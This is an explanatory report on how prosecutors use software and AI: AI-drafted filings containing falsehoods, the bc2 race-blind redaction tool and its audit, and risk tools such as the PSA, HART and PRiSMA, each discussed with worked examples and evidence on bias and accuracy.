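CalMatters reports that prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four criminal cases over two months, after using generative AI to write or proofread them. The documents were briefs and similar filings that made legal arguments in existing cases, not charges, and nothing in the reporting suggests that AI chose whom to prosecute or for what.

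In January 2026, the California Supreme Court asked an appeals court to consider investigating further how extensive the alleged misconduct was and whether it had affected the cases. It also overturned a ruling that would have protected the district attorney from sanctions. In August, the appeals court appointed a judge to examine the matter.

A former prosecutor who handled three of the cases blamed the office in a sworn declaration. The prosecutor said a supervisor had urged staff to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and had then refused to let the prosecutor immediately report the mistakes and apologise. The prosecutor also cited illness and a heavier workload after senior colleagues left. The prosecutor made these claims while facing possible sanctions, and the office did not immediately respond to CalMatters' request for comment.

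The declaration also states that the prosecutor is still not certain which errors came from their own drafting. If the same uncertainty arises over a charging memo, nobody can tell whether a person or a program first proposed the charge unless the office has kept the prompt and the software's first draft.

### The case for drafting tools

Advocates first argue that software reduces prosecutors' workload. ProsecutionAI says that drafting a "speaking complaint", a charging document that recounts the alleged crime in detail, once took a week and now takes a few hours. This is a sales claim, but much of the drafting is routine: copying names and dates, setting out the elements of the offence, and attaching the right statute to each count. Fei and Wu argue that relieving prosecutors of repetitive work lets them concentrate on the most important decisions. Losey (2024), in *Prosecutors and AI*,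 makes a similar case for American prosecutors and insists on human oversight so that justice remains a human ideal.

Advocates also hope for fairer decisions, and ProsecutionAI claims that its product can reduce racial bias. Human decision-makers do have biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%, and other research in which officials who had just approved one asylum claim were less likely to approve the next. Neither heat nor worry about recent decisions affects a program. The Columbia result on race is also mildly encouraging, although a tool can treat Black and White suspects equally and still be too ready to charge both.

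The argument about time is stronger if prosecutors spend the time they save reading files and considering alternatives. They might instead use it to charge more people. Pulvino and colleagues point out that faster drafting lets the justice system handle more. Some minor cases now end without a charge partly because nobody has time to write one, and a tool that drafts a theft charge in a minute removes that obstacle. An office that adopts such a tool should track whether its declination rate falls.

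An office can also have the software write the best argument for dropping or diverting each case, and require the prosecutor to read it alongside the draft charge. For the storeroom case, this second memo should say that nobody has interviewed the foreman, that the tools are worth only £900, and that the suspect might agree to pay for them. Before relying on the software, the office could repeat the Columbia test on a small scale by adding serious flaws to 20 closed files and running each one 30 times. Those 600 drafts would show how often the software still recommends a charge when the case should end.

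## Hiding race from the prosecutor who decides

Prosecutors' offices can also use language models to withhold information from a prosecutor. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make a first decision on many cases without being told the race of anyone involved, and most offices use software to remove that information from the police report. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that offices used the main program, bc2, for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. This is the largest documented use of language models within the charging decision. bc2 does not recommend a charge or score the case.

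### Two decisions on one case

In *Blinding prosecutors to defendants' race* (2015), Sah, Robertson and Baughman proposed hiding defendants' race from prosecutors, arguing that unconscious bias can affect which crimes they charge and how they bargain. San Francisco tried this in 2019, and Yolo County built it into its case-management system in 2021. California's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022) required it statewide.

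Under the law, an office first removes direct means of identifying the race of the suspect, victim and witnesses from the police report and criminal record. A prosecutor who does not know the removed details reads what is left and decides only whether to charge. In a second review, a prosecutor reads the full file, decides again whether to charge and chooses the offences. The law does not require a different prosecutor for this review.

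If the two decisions differ, the office must record the change and the reason for it, and must generally disclose both on request once the case is over. A prosecutor who first wanted to charge and then dropped the case therefore has to explain why. Such an explanation is unusual for a declination, and the office doesn't have to give one when both reviews reject the case.

The blind decision has no legal effect, so the prosecutor keeps full discretion. It works by recording the prosecutor's judgment before they see information that might sway it. Offices could use the same safeguard with software recommendations. But bc2 sends its redacted text straight to the prosecutor, so the software alone determines which words are hidden at the first stage.

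Offices may skip blind review for homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes, fights caught on video and several other categories. The San Bernardino County District Attorney also skips it for identity theft and computer fraud. The storeroom theft would normally go through blind review.

In early 2025, 29 of California's 58 counties told Walia and colleagues that they used bc2. Another 17 used a different method, seven did not reply, and five said they were not complying, including San Francisco, which ran the first pilot. The state provided no dedicated funding. Poggio (2025) reports in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that San Francisco's district attorney said the office needed $1.4 million and about seven more staff. Offices using bc2 reported spending about 20% more time on each case that went through blind review.

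### How bc2 redacts a report

A university research group, the Computational Policy Lab, developed bc2 and gives it away. The program has four stages:

1. **Read the document.** A computer-vision service turns the police report, including scanned pages, into text.
2. **Find the narrative.** GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, copies out the passages written in full sentences. It leaves behind the form fields, which often list race and address.
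3. **Redact.** GPT-4.1 replaces names, mentions of race, some physical descriptions and places with labelled placeholders. Each person should keep the same label throughout.
4. **Check for other changes.** The program compares the new text with the original. If too much has changed outside the placeholders, by default more than 10% of the characters, it rejects the result and tries again.

Walia and colleagues published their instructions to the model. Applied to an invented Californian version of the storeroom case, they would produce roughly this, with placeholders in capitals:

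| Police report | Redacted version |
|---|---|
| Officer Dana Ruiz went to Hallam Builders, 48 Alder Street, in Eastfield. Owner Peter Novak said that Marcus Reed (B/M, 24, black hair) had kept a key. Footage shows Reed in a black jacket taking two drills. Reed said foreman Luis Ortega had lent them to him. | OFFICER 1 went to BUSINESS 1, ADDRESS 1 ON STREET 1, in NEIGHBORHOOD 1. OWNER 1 said that SUSPECT 1 (A RACE 1 MALE, 24, HAIR COLOR 1 hair) had kept a key. Footage shows SUSPECT 1 in a black jacket taking two drills. SUSPECT 1 said FOREMAN 1 had lent them to him. |

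"B/M" is police shorthand for a Black male. The black jacket stays because the colour describes an object. The suspect's explanation also stays, so the prosecutor can still ask whether anyone has spoken to the foreman. California requires offices to hide only the names and the race in this paragraph, but bc2 also hides the firm, address, neighbourhood and hair colour.

Redaction could sometimes hide a reason to drop a case. For example, a robbery victim might describe a fair-haired attacker when the police have arrested a man with dark hair. The prosecutor could still see the contradiction if the model replaced the two hair colors with differently numbered placeholders. Otherwise, the prosecutor would not find it until the second review.

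### What the audit measured

Walia and colleagues helped build bc2, so they were auditing their own product, though the audit was unusually open. They used 819 public-records requests to collect 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. They tested the redaction on 1,067 of these reports that had narratives of at least 250 words and no details already blacked out.

A narrative passed only if bc2 had removed every name, every mention of race and every physical description of the relevant kinds, so one missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counted as a failure. By this measure, 3.3% of narratives failed. When the team also counted missed places, 6.7% failed.

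An earlier version of bc2 failed that broader test on 30.0% of narratives. It missed some abbreviations, such as "W/F" for a White female, and phrases in foreign languages that hinted at ethnicity. The team rewrote the instructions and tested the new version on the same reports, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new reports.

A more capable model, GPT-5.5, looked for the failures. A person checked 103 documents to correct for its mistakes, but only 25 of those had at least 250 words, so the 96.7% figure is less precise than it appears.

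The team also checked whether a reader could still guess the arrested person's race. Another language model rated the clues to race in 1,445 reports. A statistical model then used the ratings to pick out the non-White arrestee in pairs of cases from the same county, where one arrestee was White and the other was not. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information available | Pairs judged correctly |
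|---|---|
| Full report | 82.1% |
| After hiding what California requires | 70.2% |
| After hiding everything bc2 targets | 62.7% |
| Only basics such as the alleged offence and county demographics | 52.9% |

A prosecutor has to know the basics, so only the accuracy above 52.9% comes from clues that software could hide. After the state's redactions, 17.3 points of that remain. bc2's additional redactions remove another 7.5:

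7.5 ÷ 17.3 ≈ 0.43

Walia and colleagues calculate 43.1% from unrounded figures. Their calculation assumes perfect redaction, because they removed whole categories of clue from the statistical model instead of using bc2's actual output. A prosecutor who knows the county well might also guess better or worse than the model.

California's March 2022 draft law would have required offices to remove "all means" of identifying race. The final law covers only "direct means", and a neighbourhood is at most an indirect clue. Walia and colleagues suggest requiring offices to remove places and more physical details too. This seems sensible because bc2 already hides them and prosecutors get them back at the second review.

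### Why the offices' error rate is lower

Offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports bc2 processed in 2025, about a fifth of the audit's 3.3%. The two figures measure different things. The offices counted only cases in which a prosecutor noticed a missed detail and gave it as a reason the blind review could not go ahead. A prosecutor could easily overlook a surname in a long report, or notice it and continue the review. The audit searched long narratives line by line and counted some borderline details as failures. It also tested the latest version of bc2, while offices may have used earlier versions in 2025.

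The offices' figure also has a problem with its denominator. The published counts reproduce it as follows:

1,138 missed redactions ÷ 162,931 reports ≈ 0.7%

The 162,931 reports include 93,091 from Los Angeles County, which did not report how many of its reviews failed or why. Without Los Angeles, the failure rate is about 1.6%.

The rates behind that average vary widely by county. Contra Costa County recorded missed redactions in about 3.8% of its reports, while San Luis Obispo County recorded two in more than 10,000 reports. Because both counties used the same software, a gap this large probably means that some offices record misses much more carefully than others, though local police may also write their reports differently.

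Offices blamed a prosecutor's prior knowledge of the case or exposure to identifying information 3,680 times, more than three times as often as they blamed missed redactions. Better redaction software would not help when a prosecutor had already discussed the arrest with the officer.

### Whether blinding changes charging

In *Blind Justice* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues evaluated the San Francisco pilot, which used an older redaction program. Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the roughly 400 felony cases that went through blind review, compared with 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the team found no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

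There may have been little bias to remove. The same team found no significant difference in charging rates between White suspects and similar Black or Hispanic suspects in six years of the office's earlier decisions. Assignment was also not fully random, because a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

The pilot did show how much the full file mattered. Prosecutors changed their decision in 144 of 416 cases:

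| Blind decision | Finally charged | Finally dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Drop | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors favoured charging 68% of the cases at the blind stage but charged only 57% in the end. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been harsher without personal details, or may have expected the full file to contain more evidence. Prosecutors may also have chosen "charge" when unsure, to avoid having to explain a later change from dismissal to charge. The second review has to be thorough, because many of those 95 people could face charges if a busy office treated it as a formality.

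Yolo County's district attorney told Poggio that a study of the county's data found no statistically significant variation in charging by race. This finding is reassuring about the county's decisions, but it does not show that blinding made them fairer.

A larger trial should be more informative. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to randomly assign 49,000 cases in five offices to blind or ordinary review, mainly to test whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. They calculated that the trial would have about an 81% chance of detecting an effect if the gap was 2.75 percentage points and blinding removed 90% of it, but it could easily miss a smaller effect. In September 2026, Walia and colleagues wrote that a trial had recently ended but gave no results.

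### Where prosecutors show bias

How much blinding could achieve depends on how biased prosecutors' decisions are, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Race and Class*, an experiment by Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), 467 American prosecutors considered a hypothetical case. The suspect was either Black or White, and either a fast-food worker or an accountant (University of Utah, *Baughman Co-Authors Study on Prosecutors' Race and Class Biases*). Neither race nor class had a detectable effect. A great strength of the experiment is that the facts were otherwise identical, but prosecutors may be more careful in an online exercise than after reviewing dozens of files in a day.

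Studies of real cases have found bias more often, though unrecorded differences between cases could explain some of the apparent bias. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues describe a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, which found that the sentencing gap between Black and White defendants came mainly from the initial charges, especially those with mandatory minimum sentences. In *Partisan Prosecutions*, Yntiso (2022) found that narrowly elected Republican prosecutors sought tougher charges than Democrats, but only against Black defendants.

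Both findings concern how severely prosecutors charge people, but California's blind stage covers only whether to charge them. Stanford Law School's *The California Racial Justice Act of 2020, Explained* (2024) describes a Contra Costa County murder case in which a judge dismissed gang enhancements, which lengthen a sentence, against four young Black men. The judge relied partly on data showing racial bias in charging. Blind review would not have prevented this, because prosecutors choose enhancements at the second stage. A prosecutor could write down a provisional offence before learning the suspect's race, but California's law forbids choosing individual charges at the blind stage.

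Charging decisions in England and Wales differ by ethnicity. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disproportionality* (2024) reports on about 195,000 cases from 2018 to 2021. Prosecutors charged 69.6% of White British suspects and 81.3% of those with a mixed White and Black background. After researchers adjusted for factors such as age, sex and type of offence, the odds of a charge were still more than twice as high for suspects of mixed heritage. A closer look at 400 files found no difference in previous convictions or the seriousness of the offence.

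In 2017, a government-commissioned review had already recommended redacting names and ethnicity, and the service told the Law Gazette that it "fully supports race-blind decision making". Blinding would target the right decision there. But the service's research also found that police described mixed-ethnicity suspects and their actions in more negative terms, and a program like bc2 would leave most of those words in.

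### Bias already in the file

Some public defenders object that blinding comes too late. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that cases still come from overpoliced, predominantly Black and brown neighbourhoods, and that prosecutors eventually learn the suspect's race anyway. Redaction cannot undo a biased arrest, and it does not remove the suspect's criminal record, which may be longer because police stopped them more often.

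Body-camera research supports part of this objection. Harrington and Shaffer, in *Learning About Police Bias*, studied the gradual introduction of cameras in North Carolina and found that the cameras reduced racial disparities in incarceration by 14%. Changes in arrests explained only about a sixth of the reduction, and the rest came from later decisions. Before the cameras arrived, prosecutors who trusted police reports more produced larger disparities than colleagues in the same unit.

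Footage can correct a biased police report, but it also shows the suspect's face, so prosecutors cannot use it at the blind stage. Their first decision may depend on the police account alone. An office that uses blind review should have prosecutors watch important footage before the final decision, especially if they have already recorded a decision to charge.

Another objection is that some prosecutors use their knowledge of race to reduce disparities. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer 2023) found evidence of this in how North Carolina prosecutors treated previous convictions. Tambornino uses these findings in *Justice without Sight?* to argue that California's law could stop prosecutors from correcting earlier bias. That argument seems overstated, because prosecutors learn the suspect's race before making the final decision. They may still hesitate to depart from the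 blind decision if they have to explain why in writing.

Prosecutors also differ a great deal. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) estimate that a North Carolina prosecutor one standard deviation below the average reduces the racial gap in incarceration by 1.3 percentage points, about 40% of the gap. Blinding could restrain a biased prosecutor but hamper one who offsets bias, so an office-wide average might show no effect. California's records would let an office check, for each prosecutor, how often the second review turns a blind "drop" into a charge for Black suspects and for White suspects.

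## Forecasting risk to divert, drop or detain

A suspect's full file may contain a risk score, which estimates the chance that the person will commit a new offence or miss a court date. A risk-assessment instrument, which is a formula or model, calculates this score mainly from the person's criminal record. Developers built most of these instruments for judges, probation officers or police, but the scores can also affect a prosecutor's choices. A low score may support dropping a minor case, a medium score may make someone eligible for diversion, and a high score may support a request for detention. Some tools for prosecutors make their own forecasts. Shanghai's System 206 assesses how dangerous a suspect is, and Colombia's prosecutors built a tool to help them decide when to seek detention.

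Pizarro Zúñiga thinks such tools could make detention requests more proportionate and less dependent on intuition or stigma. But the Justice Studies Center's list of prohibited uses includes systems that determine a person's risk of reoffending automatically, without human supervision.

A risk score is not evidence of guilt. Someone accused of stealing tools from a storeroom would get the same score whether or not the foreman had lent him the tools.

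### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an office uses a tool to score 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 will reoffend. The tool flags 60 of those 100 as high risk and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged people who will reoffend is:

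60 ÷ 240 = 0.25

The tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, but only one in four of the people it flags will do so. This is because the base rate, the share of the whole group who will reoffend, is only 10%. The tool wrongly flags a fifth of the 900 people who will not reoffend, which is 180 people, compared with the 60 it flags correctly.

Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it is for rare defects in case files. This tool is right 78% of the time, but one that never flagged anyone would be right 90% of the time. The scores are still informative, because a flagged person is almost five times as likely to reoffend as an unflagged one (25% against about 5%).

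This tool would be more useful for leniency than for detention. If prosecutors sought to detain everyone it flagged, they would be asking courts to lock up 240 people, 180 of whom would not have reoffended. If they used it to help choose minor cases to drop, about 5% of the people it did not flag would reoffend.

### Scoring the storeroom suspect

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an American tool used in pretrial release decisions. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, describes it as information for judicial officers that does not replace their discretion. Prosecutors often see the same scores before they argue for or against release.

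The PSA uses nine factors to predict whether a released person will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. Suppose police in an American county arrest the storeroom suspect. He is 24, has one conviction for a misdemeanour, is awaiting trial on another charge, and missed one court date last year. The table below shows how he would score using the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Each cell gives his points and the maximum, and a dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

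| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 0 of 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 0 of 2 |
| Current offence is violent and suspect is 20 or younger | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| Another charge pending | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 of 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 0 of 1 | – |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
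| Earlier violent conviction | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 0 of 2 | – |
| **Total** | **4 of 7** | **5 of 13** | **2 of 7** |

The PSA then converts the first two totals to a scale from 1 to 6:

| Scaled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
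| Points for a missed hearing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| Points for a new arrest | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

He gets a 4 on both scales. For violence, the PSA gives only a yes-or-no flag, and he isn't flagged because he has fewer than the 4 violence points required. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids real users from combining the three results into one or, to prevent mistakes, from scoring anyone by hand.

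The pending charge matters most. Without it, his new-arrest total would fall from 5 points to 2, and his scaled score from 4 to 2. No court has tested that charge, so an earlier decision to charge him, even on a weak case, makes him look riskier the next time police arrest him. A prosecutor who relies on the score should check what the pending case is and whether it is likely to survive.

A local policy then matches the scores to release conditions, so the same two 4s could lead to supervision in one county and unconditional release in another. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) used arrests in Illinois from 2016 to 2020 and found that each one-point increase on the new-arrest scale broadly matched a similar rise in new arrests. The possible exceptions were small and came at the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, which are the two steps the pending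 charge adds to this suspect's score.

The PSA covers only the period before trial, so it suits detention requests better than decisions to divert or drop a case, for which a prosecutor would want to know what happens over a longer period.

The choice of tool can also affect a person's risk rating. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes an Iowa case in which one tool rated a man named Gordon as high-risk for another sexual offence and another rated him as average.

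### HART and the way out of prosecution in Durham

In England, a risk score could affect whether a case reached a prosecutor. Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. It predicted whether, over the next two years, an arrested person would commit a serious offence (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk).

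Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution, was open to people in the moderate band. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, people who completed Checkpoint avoided a charge, and people in the high band were not eligible. The score was formally advisory. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked on HART, stress that custody officers kept their discretion and often had information that the model lacked.

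*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes HART as a random forest, the kind of model that the Zacatecas team later used to rank cases. Each of its 509 decision trees voted for a band. The developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Its 34 inputs included age, gender, the current offence, the number and timing of earlier offences, the number of police intelligence reports about the person, and two measures based on the person's postcode.

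HART's developers also chose to treat underestimating someone's risk as worse than overestimating it, and accepted roughly two overestimates for each underestimate. Senior police officers took part in this policy choice.

Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the model. Oswald and colleagues call the test independent, but Urwin was Durham's head of criminal justice, so only the data were independent. They covered 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used in training. Scantamburlo and colleagues reproduce the results, which work out as follows:

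| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Moderate risk | 10% | 64% | 27% |
| Low risk | 2% | 19% | 79% |

HART put people in the right risk band 62.8% of the time. Random guessing in the same proportions would have been right 41% of the time, and calling everyone moderate risk, 48%. The low-risk forecasts were the most reliable, and the high-risk ones were wrong about two times in three.

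Those high-risk errors made diversion less likely. More than half of the people HART rated high risk went on to commit only a less serious offence, so they belonged in the moderate band, the group Checkpoint was for. Figures obtained by Fair Trials show that HART scored about 12,200 people, some more than once, and produced 3,292 high-risk forecasts. If those forecasts were as accurate as in 2013, about 2,200 were wrong. Fair Trials could not establish how many of these people police charged as a result, and some would have been ineligible for Checkpoint for other reasons.

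A later comparison found little difference in accuracy between HART and the custody officers it advised. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2% for people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. HART had to choose among three risk bands, so Fair Trials was unfair to call its result no better than flipping a coin, which has only two outcomes. Still, a gain of 1.6 percentage points is a weak reason to run a complicated model. HART's largest reported lead was in low-risk forecasts, where it was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%.

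The main public dispute was about postcodes. HART's inputs included the first part of a person's postcode and a code from Mosaic, a marketing database in which the credit-reference company Experian sorts households into types. Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) revealed that the types had names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". The developers argued that in a random forest no single input could determine the forecast. But they had also acknowledged, in a draft of their own paper quoted in Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham*, that if police paid more attention to high-risk postcodes, they would make more arrests there, which would make those postcodes look riskier in the next version of the model.

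Big Brother Watch (2019) learned after a long freedom-of-information dispute that Durham had dropped the Mosaic data less than three weeks after the exposé. The force stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, although Fair Trials dates its use to 2021. Durham cited the cost of constantly updating the model and meeting legal and ethical requirements. An office that wants a risk tool should budget for that work from the start, since a model trained on arrests from 2008 to 2012 grows less reliable as policing and crime change. HART is still cited in British debates. A joint letter published by EFF (2025) opposes weaker safeguards on automated decisions by police and gives HART's use of postcodes to inform charging decisions as an example.

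### PRiSMA and requests for detention in Colombia

Colombia's national prosecution service, the Fiscalía General de la Nación, built a risk tool for its prosecutors. Colombian law lets them ask a judge to detain an accused person to ensure the person appears in court, to prevent obstruction of justice, or to protect the community and victims. According to the service's presentation on the tool, *Herramienta PRiSMA*, prosecutors rely on the third ground for most offences, so they usually have to predict reoffending with incomplete information.

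PRiSMA estimates that risk with gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Its inputs describe the person, the current case, and earlier offences, arrests, detention measures and time in prison. A prosecutor could download a PDF of the person's history and predicted risk from the case-management system and use it at the detention hearing. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2025) says that a high score could support a request for a more restrictive measure, that a low score could support a request for a milder one, and that the prosecutor makes the decision. That puts PRiSMA at the *recommend* level.

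The service tested the model on cases from 2012 to 2017:

| | Lowest-risk tenth | Highest-risk tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 13% | 86% |
| Reoffended within two years, if not detained | 3.6% | 65.2% |
| Average number of earlier arrests | 0.43 | 6.43 |

The model separated the two groups very well, but its percentages look too high at both ends, which would matter to a judge who read "86%" in a PDF. Some of the gap could exist because the observed rates leave out everyone judges detained.

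The service also used the scores to criticise its own prosecutors. In its data, they requested detention for 37% of the lowest-risk tenth and 49% of the highest-risk tenth. After the judges ruled, 21% of the lowest-risk tenth and 34% of the highest-risk tenth were in jail. The service called this unjust and a poor use of scarce prison places. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, because PRiSMA covers only one of the three legal grounds for detention. A murder suspect with no record could get a low score and still be likely to flee or threaten witnesses.

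In 2018, judges jailed 24,332 accused people before trial. The service projected that jailing the 24,332 with the highest scores instead would have cut expected repeat offences among those left free by 25%, from 23,786 to 17,876. It also projected that judges could have jailed 36% fewer people without increasing repeat offences. These figures assume that prosecutors and judges would follow the ranking exactly, and that the model's forecasts were accurate for people who had not been released. Researchers have run trials to test whether officials follow scores.

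The pilot began in May 2019, with ten prosecutors in five cities. In *El proceso y el precrimen*, Fernández Villamizar (2021) examines PRiSMA through Kafka's *The Trial* and the science-fiction story *The Minority Report*. She argues that the tool weakens the accused's ability to mount a defence, blurs the line between accuser and judge, and undermines the presumption of innocence by basing detention on dangerousness alone. Colombian law already allowed detention for danger to the community, so PRiSMA did not create that last problem. Her objection about the defence is strong, though, because a lawyer can dispute a prosecutor's reasons more easily than the combined output of many decision trees.

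The service suspended PRiSMA because of a high risk of bias, and the tool was still on standby in September 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Fiscalía General de la Nación's *Resolución 0-0077* (2026) later set a general policy for responsible AI use, partly to help the service expand its AI projects.

### Missing outcomes and unequal errors

All three tools suffer from selective labels. An office can see whether released people reoffend, but it never learns what detained people would have done if released. Pizarro Zúñiga gives the example of a defendant's demeanour at a hearing, which can influence the decision to detain but does not appear in the data.

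Suppose 100 suspects have identical records, and 50 of them have threatened the victim in their case. The threats are in the witness statements, which the tool does not use. Prosecutors read the statements and have those 50 suspects detained.

| Group | What happened | Would reoffend if released | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who made threats | Detained | 20 | Nothing |
| 50 who did not | Released | 5 | 5 reoffended |
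| All 100 | | 25 (25%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

A model trained on these data would estimate a 10% risk for people with this record. If an office then followed the model and released all 100 people, 25 would reoffend instead of the expected 10. The model could also overestimate risk. If prosecutors had detained a harmless group out of prejudice, the data would not show that its members were harmless.

The same gap affects PRiSMA's projected 25% reduction, because it depends on how risky the detained people were. An office can learn more by comparing decision-makers. If similar cases are assigned by chance to strict and lenient officials, the lenient ones will release some people whom the strict ones would have detained, and the office can see what those people do after release.

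The dispute over whether risk scores are fair began in earnest in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an American tool, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones. Scantamburlo and colleagues summarise later proofs that a tool generally cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once if groups have different base rates. The tool in the 1,000-person example flags 60% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not. In a group where 200 of 1,000 people will reoffend, the same rates would flag 120 of them and 160 others, so a flag would be right 43% of the time instead of 25%. Making a flag equally reliable in both groups would require different error rates. The mathematics is settled, but people still disagree about which kind of equality matters most and whether the base rates are real. Pizarro Zúñiga warns in the 2026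 guidance that data from selective policing can teach a model where police look for crime instead of who commits it. HART's published validation did not break the results down by group, so nobody can use it to judge whether the tool is fair.

### What prosecution itself changes

Even a perfect risk score would not tell a prosecutor whether to prosecute. It would estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, while the prosecutor needs to know how much a prosecution would change that likelihood. The difference is clear in three invented suspects:

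| Suspect | Risk if not prosecuted | Risk if prosecuted | Effect of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | None |
| B | 60% | 40% | 20 points lower |
| C | 15% | 30% | 15 points higher |

A score of the risk without prosecution would be the same for A and B, although prosecution would prevent offences only by B. It would correctly rank C as low-risk, but would not show that prosecution would double C's risk. HART's forecasts are even harder to interpret, because police had charged some of the people in its training data, cautioned some and released others without further action.

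*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2023) measured the effect of prosecution in about 67,000 nonviolent misdemeanour cases from 2004 to 2018 in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Assistant prosecutors were assigned to first hearings almost at random, and some dropped many more cases than others. The researchers measured each prosecutor's leniency from their other cases, then compared outcomes for similar defendants who had more and less lenient prosecutors.

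The method measures the effect on marginal defendants, those whom a strict prosecutor would prosecute and a lenient one would not. For them, not being prosecuted reduced the likelihood of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53%, and the number of new complaints by 60%. The effect was largest for people with no earlier record. This suggests that prosecution did harm partly by giving people a criminal record, which can make it harder to find work and lead to harsher treatment after another arrest.

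The result does not justify dropping every case, because it provides little evidence about defendants whom every prosecutor would have pursued and none about violent offences. Counting new complaints also leaves out crimes that nobody reports. But the researchers found similar benefits after the county's newly elected district attorney adopted a presumption against prosecuting many nonviolent misdemeanours in 2019.

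For a first-time suspect in a minor case, like C in the table, this evidence supports declining to prosecute more strongly than a low risk score does. It also shows how an office could misuse a high score. If a prosecutor charges a borderline suspect because the score is high, and the charge itself makes reoffending more likely, a new offence will seem to confirm the forecast. An office that assigns cases almost at random among many prosecutors could repeat the Suffolk study on its closed cases to estimate how its charges affect reoffending, which neither HART nor PRiSMA could do.

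### Clearing old cannabis convictions in bulk

Prosecutors have also used software to be lenient on a large scale. California voters legalised recreational cannabis for adults in 2016 and let people with old cannabis convictions apply to have them reduced or dismissed. Few applied, because applying usually meant finding a lawyer and going to court. San Francisco received 23 applications in the first year.

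The city's district attorney, George Gascón, decided to clear eligible convictions without waiting for applications. Staff began by reading records by hand. The non-profit Code for America then supplied software that read conviction data in bulk, checked each entry against the legal criteria and filled in the court forms. In February 2019, Gascón's office announced that the software had found 8,132 eligible convictions, bringing the total to 9,362. A year later, Los Angeles County's district attorney sought the dismissal of about 66,000 convictions with Code for America's help, affecting some 53,000 people.

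This software applied rules about the offence, the date and the person's record rather than making predictions, so anyone could check a result against the rule. Prosecutors still had discretion in setting the rules. In Los Angeles, the district attorney went beyond the legal minimum and included, among others, people aged 50 or over and people with no felony conviction in the past ten years. The software then applied that choice to tens of thousands of records.

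A 2018 state law moved the process to the *default* level. The state's justice department had to identify convictions that were potentially eligible, and prosecutors had until 1 July 2020 to object to relief in particular cases. If they did not object, the court had to reduce or dismiss the conviction.

Software alone could not clear all the records. In January 2022, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that courts had still not fully processed at least 34,000 cannabis records. The legislature passed another law that year to set new deadlines. People with uncleared records could still have trouble when applying for jobs or housing, even though nobody had objected to clearing those records.

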